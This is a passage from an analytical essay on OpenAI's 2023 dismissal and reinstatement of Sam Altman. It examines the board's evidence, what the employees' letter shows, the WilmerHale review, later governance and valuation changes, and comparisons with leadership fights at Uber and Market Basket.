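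The safety-review allegation had the same weakness. It depended on what Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's senior lawyers, actually thought, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought he knew whether Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go through the safety board, but later realized he didn't know. His memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether the directors had done so. When the lawyer questioning him asked why he had not approached those people himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

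Much of the directors' written case depended on Murati, who was now working to bring Altman back. This helps to explain why they had so little proof to offer when employees, and then Shear, asked for it. The allegations may still have been true. Murati has since confirmed under oath the one about the safety review, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view, though he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

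The board's most damaging mistake was choosing Murati as interim chief executive. She thought Altman told different people opposite things and was not always candid with her. But she described her complaints as "very much around management", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, and testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. Later she was the first to sign the employees' letter, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as described in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

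The directors seem to have mistaken Murati's criticism of Altman for support for dismissing him. The mistake was understandable, since Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her beforehand. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that her own choice would decide it. But Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she had known at every point what she needed to do, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Either way, the directors should have asked her directly whether she would run the company if Altman's supporters fought back.

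The board had not prepared anyone else for Altman's firing. Microsoft heard at the last minute, and Nadella later complained that he never got an explanation. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #10*, Altman wrote that the board published its announcement right after his video call ended. That left OpenAI's managers no time to work out what to tell their teams.

### The case for secrecy

The directors had a serious argument for telling almost no one. Sutskever believed that Altman, if warned, would make the discussions "disappear", and he sent the memo as a self-deleting email because he worried it would leak. Altman might have tried to change the board before it could vote, for example by pressing for Toner's departure, which he and Sutskever had already discussed. Without her, the vote against Altman would have been three to two at best, and he would have needed to win over only one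 of the three.

Altman's behaviour after the dismissal suggests that Sutskever was right to worry. The New Yorker reported that Altman flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", though he has said that he at first intended to accept the decision and that other people persuaded him to fight it. By his own account, his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. With a week's warning, he could have made those calls before the vote.

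Checking the evidence would also have put the directors' plan at risk by making a leak more likely. Sutskever's memo mentioned at least six colleagues who could have confirmed or corrected parts of it. Suppose, for illustration, that six colleagues each independently had a 10 per cent chance of letting Altman know about the inquiry. The chance that at least one of them would do so is about 47 per cent.

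The directors who removed Altman could not easily have prepared for Friday afternoon and still surprised him, because anyone whose help they sought in advance might have warned him on Thursday.

However, this argument covers only the time before the vote. Once Altman knew, the directors had nothing left to hide from him. They could have had a detailed statement ready for staff, called Microsoft and the main investors within the hour, and asked outside lawyers to interview the witnesses named in the memo. They may have been protecting Murati as a source, but they knew about the launch of ChatGPT, the startup fund and the GPT-4 enhancements independently of her, and could have told employees about all three on the first day.

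The board could also have suspended Altman during an investigation. He might have fought a suspension just as hard, and it would have left him with more standing inside the company. But employees would have found it harder to demand that directors resign for only seeking an inquiry. The board eventually got an investigation as part of the settlement.

### What can the letter tell us?

These faults make it plausible that staff objected to how the board acted, but the letter is poor evidence that they did. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

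Consider three explanations of the letter: staff opposed any removal of Altman, they opposed only an unexplained one, or they signed under pressure. Start by treating these as equally likely, at one third each. Then suppose that the chance of a nearly unanimous letter is 0.9 if staff opposed any removal, 0.8 if they opposed an unexplained one, and 0.7 if they signed under pressure. The rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the letter and divides by the total. For opposition to any removal, this gives

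*(1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.7) = 0.9 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.38*

The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the same employees then heard all the board's reasons, voted in a secret ballot, and still chose to bring Altman back. It assumes the chance of this result is 0.9 if staff opposed any removal, 0.3 if they opposed only an unexplained one, and 0.4 if they had signed the letter under pressure.

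| Explanation | Before the letter | After the letter | After the letter and the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff opposed any removal | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Staff opposed an unexplained removal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Staff signed under pressure | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The letter is little help in choosing among the three explanations, because all three make it likely. An informed secret ballot would have been far better evidence, because its result would have depended much more on which explanation was true.

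The example also leaves out an explanation that fits several people who have testified. An employee could accept that the board had good reasons to remove Altman and still sign the letter because the company seemed about to collapse. Sutskever and Campbell both said they signed because they feared collapse, and Murati said she wanted Altman back for the same reason. If this explanation started with the same probability as each of the other three and, like opposition to any removal, made the letter 90 per cent likely, those two explanations would tie as the most probable, at about 0.27 each.

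### How people reacted when the grounds came out

There was never a vote, but the directors' reasons gradually became public. If staff and investors had objected mainly to the lack of an explanation, some might have been expected to change their minds.

Toner set out some of the grounds for the dismissal in a podcast interview in May 2024. No new employ
letter followed, and no investor is known to have called for Altman to go. The New Yorker's much more detailed article of April 2026 drew on interviews with more than 100 people. Many current and former employees told its reporters they were shocked at how little OpenAI had disclosed about the law firm's review of the dismissal. Some board members said that doubts about the review could lead to another investigation.

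This is the best sign that some staff wanted an explanation. But the article does not give a number for "many", and people unhappy with a company are more likely to talk to reporters investigating its chief executive. One current employee, who replied publicly under the name roon, defended the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and said that his team was among the largest research programmes at OpenAI. Roon does not discuss whether Altman is honest in the posts that thezvi quotes.

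The trial brought the same allegations to a much larger audience in May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had a "clean, reassuring story" about how to govern AI. Again, there was no visible revolt at OpenAI.

Investors seem to have been untroubled. By the time of the trial, OpenAI's latest funding round had valued it at about $852 billion, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. That was almost ten times the valuation in the November 2023 share sale. The buyers could have heard Toner's podcast and read Sutskever's deposition, so the allegations did not deter them from investing. They might not oppose a stronger board, though, and investors who did mind the allegations could have put their money elsewhere.

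### Why the later silence proves little

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown to about 4,500. Even if nobody had left, the people who faced the original decision would be about 17 per cent of the staff. The rest joined after Altman returned, and many of them knew about the crisis when they accepted the job.

Many of the critics have also left, including Sutskever, Murati and Campbell in 2024. According to Sarkariforms, Campbell testified that when OpenAI closed her team, which prepared for the risks of very advanced AI, about half its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". Former employees can criticize Altman publicly much more easily than current ones, so a lack of protest inside OpenAI may partly reflect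 who is still there.

Those who stayed have more to lose. A stake worth $2 million at the 2023 valuation would be worth almost $20 million at a valuation of $852 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares to the public. Criticism may carry other risks. The New Yorker reported that Josh Kushner, the head of Thrive Capital, called Murati after she left to start her own company. He told her that he was concerned about her reputation and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". The reporters thought this sounded like a veiled threat. A representative for Kushner said the account lacked context, and Altman said he had not known about the call.

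Staff also had no decision to make in 2024 or 2026, because nobody was proposing to remove Altman. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, a newspaper column published just after the trial began, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" under the new directors. An employee who concluded from the allegations that the old board had been right would have had no obvious way to act on that conclusion except to resign.

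Adding this silence to the Bayesian example makes almost no difference. Suppose the chance of no revolt is 0.95 if staff opposed any removal, 0.85 if they opposed an unexplained one, and 0.9 if they signed under pressure. The probabilities of these three explanations then move from 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29 after the letter to 0.39, 0.31 and 0.29.

The first hours of the crisis are more informative than the years since. On Friday, Microsoft promised to work with Murati before it had heard any reasons for the removal, which suggests that it was not determined to resist every removal. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned that day did not wait to see whether the board would explain itself, and probably would have opposed almost any dismissal of Altman. But they were only four people, and most of their colleagues were still at their jobs on Saturday. The directors could have told those colleagues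 about the startup fund and the safety reviews that day, but did not.

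## What became of the people and rules that had checked Altman?

If staff and investors punish people who try to check a chief executive, the directors who removed Altman should have fared badly afterwards, his defenders should have gained, and the rules that allowed his removal should have weakened. By late 2026, enough had happened to test these predictions roughly.

### Careers after the crisis

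In the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats but D'Angelo kept his, so voting against Altman did not automatically mean losing a seat. He was still on the board when OpenAI recapitalized in October 2025, and by then had joined the committee that oversees safety.

Toner and McCauley had no equity in OpenAI, and neither depended on the company for a living. Toner kept working at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and became its interim executive director in 2025. But both lost their say over OpenAI and could now only criticize it from outside.

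Some of Altman's defenders later took on bigger roles. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest the day Altman was fired, became chief scientist when Sutskever left in May 2024. Brockman is still president and now also runs the applications business. Neither promotion was clearly a reward for loyalty, because Pachocki was already director of research and Brockman was a founder. Brockman had not regained his board seat by the recapitalization.

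Sutskever's wealth is the strongest evidence against the idea that the people who had checked Altman were simply punished. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) described him as one of the company's largest individual shareholders. The increase roughly matches the rise in OpenAI's share price over those months, so he had probably sold little. At the price investors paid in November 2026, the same holding would be worth about $10 billion.

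Brockman's stake was about four times as large as Sutskever's, at almost $30 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). But the gap might well have existed before the crisis, and Sutskever may also have given up some unvested units when he left. Altman, who took no stake in the recapitalized company, is poorer than either of them. Forbes puts his whole fortune at $3.1 billion, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*.

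OpenAI also gave up one of its ways of punishing critics. In May 2024, the month Sutskever resigned, press reports caused an outcry over agreements that barred former employees from criticizing the company and a rule that departing employees could lose vested units unless they signed a release. OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested units and released most former employees from the agreements.

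### The companies Sutskever and Murati founded

Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company raised $1 billion that September, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. It had no product to sell at the time of either round. Investors in the first round included Sequoia, which had reportedly worked to bring Altman back.

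Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another of OpenAI's investors. Josh Kushner of Thrive had told Murati he was concerned about her reputation. Whatever he meant, other investors were still willing to fund her company.

During its fundraising in October 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked investors not to back five rival companies, including Safe Superintelligence. This looks more like ordinary commercial rivalry than revenge, since the other four had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal, apart from Anthropic's brief merger talks with the old board.

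Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had refused to sign the employees' letter, also raised money for an investment fund he started. The fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by August 2025.

None of this shows that investors approved of the attempt to check Altman. They were paying for scarce technical skill, or in Aschenbrenner's case for a well-known set of predictions about AI, and seem not to have cared much which side anyone had taken. Murati's terms at Thinking Machines suggest that investors were not looking for checks either. Her vote on the board reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. The founding team also reportedly holds shares with 100 times the normal votes and lets her cast those votes.

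Murati had supplied evidence for dismissing Altman, but no group of directors could dismiss her from her own company without her consent.

Less is publicly known about who controls Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever became its chief executive in July 2025, after his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta, and the company has said little about who could remove him.

### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman had accepted as part of the settlement began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including OpenAI executives and members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

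The lawyers found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. They also concluded that the board's original announcement, which said he had not been consistently candid, accurately described its reasons.

Much of the summary criticizes the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, a warning to important stakeholders or a chance for him to answer the board's concerns. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the review concluded that the directors had not realized the dismissal would "destabilize" the company. Sutskever's testimony later supported both points.

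The lawyers' finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" clears him of less than it may seem to. They concluded that the board was free to dismiss him but did not have to, which left the decision to the directors' judgment. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone even when it is not obliged to, so the finding is compatible with the view that the old directors were right and with the view that they made a terrible mistake.

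The summary also says that the decision did not come from concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with the 2026 testimony, in which safety reviews feature prominently. Both can be true if the directors were worried less about a dangerous product than about whether Altman was telling them the truth about safety procedures. But the summary does not mention that any of the disputes involved safety reviews.

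OpenAI never published a full report. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that directors had instead received the findings in oral briefings, and that accounts differed on who had been briefed. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Because that person is anonymous, it is difficult to judge which account is right. If the board has no record of who attended the briefings, it handled them very informally.

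A company can have ordinary legal reasons for not writing things down. Opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain a written report, and Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, a week before the review ended. But without a written report, a director who joined in 2025 and wanted to know why a previous board had stopped trusting the chief executive would have had to rely on a short public summary and on what colleagues remembered.

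thezvi goes further and calls the investigation "mostly fake". In his reading of the New Yorker article, Taylor and Summers looked only for specific criminal conduct and wanted a way to acquit Altman. OpenAI's summary describes a wider review, which covered management and governance problems raised with the old board as well as others the lawyers found themselves. Without the report, outsiders cannot check which description is closer to the truth.

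### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

In May 2024 the former directors and their successors argued about the review in The Economist. Toner and McCauley wrote that the company had told employees and the public very little about what the lawyers found. They said senior leaders had privately accused Altman of creating a toxic culture of lying and of behaviour that amounted to psychological abuse. Their main conclusion was that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, because internal rules do not reliably withstand the pressure for profit. They wanted governments to regulate the industry.

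Taylor and Summers replied a few days later that they did not accept this account. They pointed to the scale of WilmerHale's review and said the firm had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They had been in almost daily contact with the company for six months and had found him "highly forthcoming".

The new directors' experience with Altman carries some weight, because they had probably dealt with him more intensively than the old outside directors ever did. But he had an unusually strong reason to be open with them, having just lost his job for a lack of candour. A more basic problem is that directors cannot easily notice what a chief executive has not told them. The old board learned about the startup fund and the test in India only by chance.

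The two sides disagreed more about Altman than about regulation. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI also supported effective regulation of advanced AI. Even if their account of Altman's behaviour since November was accurate, Toner and McCauley could still be right that a company's board is a poor substitute for the law.

### Altman's new supervisors

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of the review. Three outsiders joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo remained, so the board had seven members, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them.

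On paper, this was a stronger check than the one in 2023. Any four of the six outsiders could now form a majority, so they no longer needed an executive's vote.

It is less clear how willing the new directors would have been to check Altman. *OpenAI the board expands*, a commentary written that month, noted that they had no strong known ties to him and that investors had not obtained a seat. It concluded that this was "not obviously a board fully under his control" and that the new directors had a gravitas the old ones lacked. But they had all joined a company that had just expressed full confidence in him.

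The new board endorsed Altman's return, but it also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Within weeks, Altman had given up his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, so the new board had fixed at least one of the problems that led the old directors to dismiss him.

In May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever resigned, the directors set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first a member, so he helped oversee safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release.

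The safety staff fared worse. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after both leaders left. Altman's victory may not have caused this, because when Leike complained about the shortfall, Murati reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic.

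The board has kept changing. Simo gave up her seat to become an OpenAI executive, then stepped down from that job in July 2026 because of a chronic illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). Summers resigned in November 2025 after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was published. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the board, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Both come from finance, not AI safety, though they are a natural choice for a company that plans to sell shares to the public.

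### Who can remove the chief executive now?

OpenAI came close to abolishing the most important rule from 2023, the nonprofit's control of the business. In December 2024 it proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and spent its money on separate charitable projects. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

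When the recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. New investors have diluted the Foundation's stake from 26 per cent to about 22.5 per cent, but this has not reduced its control over the board, which does not depend on how many shares it owns.

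The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The Foundation must keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The Safety and Security Committee must remain part of the Foundation, with the power to stop a model's release.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be one of its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
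- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Legally, then, the check used against Altman survived his victory. But as of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors refused to dismiss a chief executive who had misled them, the Foundation could replace them, but almost the same people would be making that decision. The Foundation's board protects the company's directors from being voted out by investors, but it provides little independent judgment of Altman.

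The duties of the directors have changed too. In 2023 the nonprofit's board could put the mission ahead of all financial interests. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, except where the condition on safety and security applies. People could dispute whether that exception covers dismissing a chief executive. A board would have a good argument that it does if it dismissed him for concealing a failed safety review, but a weaker one if it simply found him untrustworthy.

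Investors also now have a way to sue the directors, which they largely lacked in 2023. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to properly balance the interests the law requires them to consider. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million can be enough. Such a case would still be hard to win, but directors considering dismissing a popular chief executive would have to take it into account.

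### What investors asked for

Investors had made some of their funding conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Microsoft, which could veto such changes, ended up with about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth $135 billion at the time, and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

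These conditions brought investors mainly financial benefits. The recapitalization removed the caps on their returns and gave them ordinary shares, which are easier to value and to sell on a stock exchange. Investors did not obtain the right to appoint or remove directors. SoftBank still paid in full after OpenAI had agreed to leave that right with the nonprofit.

This is some of the best evidence that investors can accept a formal check on a chief executive. They may have thought the Foundation's power reasonable, or at least worth tolerating for the sake of uncapped returns. But they may instead have concluded from November 2023 that no board would dare to use that power again, in which case they gave up nothing by leaving it in place.

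Microsoft by itself also has less power to pressure OpenAI than it had in 2023. The 2025 agreement ended its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing capacity, and an April 2026 deal ended its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. But OpenAI now needs far more money than it did in 2023 and raises it from many more investors. A future board would have less to fear from any single investor, but it might have to reassure all of them.

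### OpenAI's valuation since 2023

Investors have valued OpenAI as follows, starting with the share sale that the crisis interrupted:

| Date | Transaction | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sale of employees' units, agreed before the dismissal | $86 billion |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion investment | $157 billion |
| April 2025 | $40 billion investment | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Sale of employees' shares | $500 billion |
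| March 2026 | $122 billion investment | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | $15 billion investment | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's latest funding round fell short of what it had wanted. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*). The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November, and Nairametrics attributed the smaller target to concern about AI companies' huge spending on infrastructure (2026, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*). A week later the total had reportedly reached $15 billion, half the original goal (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).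 None of these reports mentions Altman's accountability as a reason for the lower valuation.

Even so, the valuation has risen more than fourteenfold in three years. Existing owners have gained less than that, because part of each new valuation is simply the cash that new investors have just put in. In March 2026, for example, $122 billion of the $852 billion was new money, and the existing business was valued at $730 billion. Allowing for this at each round, a stake worth $2 million in November 2023 would be worth about $21 million, and not the $29 million that the headline figures suggest. (This leaves out new shares issued to staff and any effect of the recapitalization on employees' units.)

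Thrive agreed on the price for OpenAI's 2023 share sale before Altman's dismissal and did not change it after his return. The sale is therefore not evidence that investors rewarded OpenAI for removing the directors who had tried to check him.

OpenAI's rivals have also become much more valuable. Anthropic, which has a trust that appoints some of its directors, was worth about $18 billion in early 2024. It reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Its value rose more than fiftyfold, while OpenAI's rose tenfold over a slightly longer period. This shows that a company could benefit from the AI boom without defeating its own board. It does not prove that investors like Anthropic's trust, because Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

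Sales growth accounts for much of the rise in OpenAI's valuation. In late 2023 the company expected revenue of about $1 billion for the year and was valued at roughly 86 times that. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate its revenue would be $40 billion a year, and its $1.25 trillion valuation is about 31 times that. Revenue has grown about fortyfold, while the valuation has grown about fourteenfold. If investors were paying extra for a chief executive whom nobody could remove, they should be paying more for each dollar of revenue, other things being equal, but they are paying much less.

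The fall in the multiple does not show that investors disliked the outcome of the crisis. Multiples usually fall as fast-growing young companies mature. OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter, and investors may be more worried about losses now than they were in 2023.

The revenue might have depended on Altman's return. If nearly all the staff had left for Microsoft, OpenAI would hardly have sold $10 billion in services in a quarter. In that sense the November 2023 settlement was worth a great deal to investors. But this compares Altman's return with the company's collapse, which became a risk when the board dismissed him and staff threatened to leave. The value of defeating the check would be the difference between what OpenAI is worth now and what it would be worth if the board had removed Altman and kept the staff. Investors never got to price that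 second company, which might have grown just as fast under Murati.

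## What happens at other companies when staff or investors take a removed chief executive's side?

At OpenAI, employees and investors both wanted Altman back, so the crisis cannot show what happens when the two groups disagree. The two groups disagreed at Uber in 2017, where large investors forced out the chief executive and some staff asked for his return. At the American supermarket chain Market Basket in 2014, a board controlled by the majority owners fired the chief executive, and staff stopped work until he came back. A different Market Basket board fired him again in 2025, and staff kept working.

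### Uber, 2017

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and was its chief executive during months of scandal in early 2017. Uber dismissed at least 20 employees after allegations of sexual harassment, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was suing it over trade secrets. Kalanick had been on leave for a week, partly because his mother had died, when two venture capitalists brought him a letter at a Chicago hotel on 20 June. He resigned that day.

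Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduced the letter, which came from five investors, including the venture firm Benchmark and the fund manager Fidelity. They held about 40 per cent of Uber's votes and 28 per cent of its stock. They demanded that Kalanick resign "immediately and permanently", give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors, support a board-led search for his successor, and hire an experienced chief financial officer. The investors were asking for a stronger check on the next chief executive as well as Kalanick's removal.

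The five investors held 40 per cent of the votes, which was not enough to dismiss Kalanick outright. Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* reported that it was unclear how they could force him out unless Garrett Camp, Uber's chairman, or Ryan Graves, one of its executives, changed sides, though one source mentioned a possible lawsuit. SiliconANGLE (2017) later guessed that at least one of them had changed sides. Kalanick said he had accepted the investors' request so that Uber could "go back to building rather than be distracted with another fight", according to BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*. He also mentioned a difficult moment in his personal life, so the same letter might not have worked a year earlier.

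Some employees started a petition for Travis Kalanick's return almost immediately. More than 1,100 signed it online in less than 12 hours, logging in with their Uber credentials. Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* called this nearly 10 per cent of the staff, not counting drivers. The investors' letter had put the workforce at over 14,000, which would make it about 8 per cent. The organizers wrote that most employees had not yet seen the petition, so the count does not measure how many would have supported it.

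The petition's signatories also asked for less than OpenAI's employees did. They wanted Kalanick back "in an operational role", which did not have to mean chief executive, and they did not threaten to leave. Uber's engineers could presumably have found other jobs, but no company had offered to hire them all together, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's employees. Even if all 1,100 signatories had resigned, Uber would have kept about nine tenths of its staff and all its drivers, and it could have replaced those who left over time.

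Employees who owned Uber shares had no clear financial reason to want Kalanick back. The company was still private, so they could not easily sell, and the investors argued that its reputation would keep eroding if he stayed. At OpenAI, by contrast, the dismissal put an agreed share sale at risk.

Uber's staff also knew much more about why the investors had acted. The press had covered the scandals for months, and the investors cited the Holder Report, a review of Uber's culture that the company had commissioned. This supports the idea that staff are more willing to accept a removal when they know the reasons for it, but only weakly. An employee who knew the reasons could also have stayed quiet simply because Kalanick had already resigned.

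But a partner at another venture investor, Kleiner Perkins, publicly supported an operational role for Kalanick. Kalanick was still on the board, and in August Benchmark sued him. Benchmark told employees that he had broken a written promise to sign agreements on the board's make-up, according to Xconomy's *Letter To Uber Staff*. Benchmark also feared that someone was manipulating the search for a successor to create "a power vacuum in which Travis could return".

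Other shareholders then asked Benchmark to leave the board and sell most of its stake (BuzzFeed News, *Uber Shareholders Defend Former CEO And Ask Rebel Investor To Leave Board*). Two of them, Shervin Pishevar and Steve Russell, said they would intervene in the lawsuit (Meyer, 2017, *Uber Investors Vow to Intervene in Benchmark Lawsuit Against Travis Kalanick*). Investors can therefore take opposite sides in a dispute over a founder, even when they own the same kind of shares.

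Kalanick did not get an operational role. Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive, appointed a chief financial officer and took Uber public in 2019.

### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket is a family-owned chain in New England. In 2014 it had 71 stores, annual revenue of $4.6 billion and 25,000 non-union employees. Arthur T. Demoulas had been chief executive since 2008. His cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas, led the branch of the family that owned 50.5 per cent of the company.

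In June 2014 a relative who usually voted with Arthur T. switched sides, giving his cousin's branch of the family control of the board. The new majority fired Arthur T. for failing to give the board information or meet with it when asked. OpenAI's directors made a similar complaint about Altman nine years later.

Market Basket's staff did far more than sign a letter. Warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh food, suppliers stopped filling orders and customers shopped elsewhere. Fortune's *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (2014) reports that at one point 68 of the 71 store managers signed a statement that they would work for nobody but Arthur T. The protests lasted six weeks. One supervisor told The Boston Globe that if it had been a poker game, "we just went all in." *We Are Market Basket*, a business school case study by Ton, Kochan and Reavis (2015),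 describes headquarters staff who went unpaid throughout and had no legal protection if the company fired them.

These workers had much worse alternatives than OpenAI's researchers had. Supermarket jobs in the United States generally paid badly and offered few benefits, and no competitor had promised to hire the whole workforce. Many had also spent decades at the company.

Market Basket's workers did not own shares, but they did have a stake in the company. It paid between 15 and 20 per cent of an eligible employee's annual wages into a profit-sharing plan, which was worth more than $612 million by the end of 2014. OnLabor's *A Backgrounder the Market Basket Strike* reports that some long-serving workers retired with more than $1 million. Arthur T. also set the size of the bonuses that all staff received several times a year. New management could have cut future contributions and bonuses,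 so workers had a financial as well as a personal reason to want him back.

The workers were hard to replace quickly, even though few had rare skills, so a small part of the staff could leave the shelves empty. Only 68 drivers delivered goods from the company's warehouses to its stores, and fresh food would spoil while the board recruited new drivers. About 22 buyers chose the products for the whole chain, and some had been there for 30 years or more.

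Going six weeks without pay is better evidence of what people wanted than a signature. But the protest was not entirely spontaneous. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware ruling on the later dismissal, found that Arthur T. had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock their doors if the other side of the family fired him. Arthur T. denied any part in the walkout. The judge compared him to Henry II, who never ordered his knights to kill Thomas Becket. As at OpenAI, some workers may have joined because their managers had.

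Laster found that the protest cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly bankrupted it. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire pressed the two sides to settle. In late August, Arthur T. and his three sisters agreed to buy their cousins' 50.5 per cent stake for $1.6 billion, which they borrowed. Arthur T. returned to work with 17 managers whom the board had also dismissed.

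Market Basket's majority owners lost control of the company, but they were paid for their shares. OpenAI's directors had no shares that Altman or Microsoft could buy, so nobody could buy them out in the same way. Market Basket's workers also won with the backing of some owners. They supported one side of the family against the other, and their protest made the company less valuable to the side that held the majority.

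Market Basket recovered well. InsideLowell recalled that business felt normal within two weeks, and the judge thought that the walkout and boycott had increased customers' loyalty. According to WBUR (2025), the company finished paying off the debt from the purchase in 2024. By 2026 it had 90 stores, more than 30,000 employees and almost $8 billion in annual revenue.

The outcome was less good for supervision of the chief executive. Arthur T. had told directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company," and he kept running it that way. When he was asked at the 2025 trial about the directors who served after his return, he could not think of anything he wanted that they had voted against.

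### Market Basket, 2025

The sisters who had helped Arthur T. buy the company challenged him next. Together they owned 60 per cent of it, he owned 28 per cent, and a family trust held the rest. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three outside directors on the five-member board, and he objected each time.

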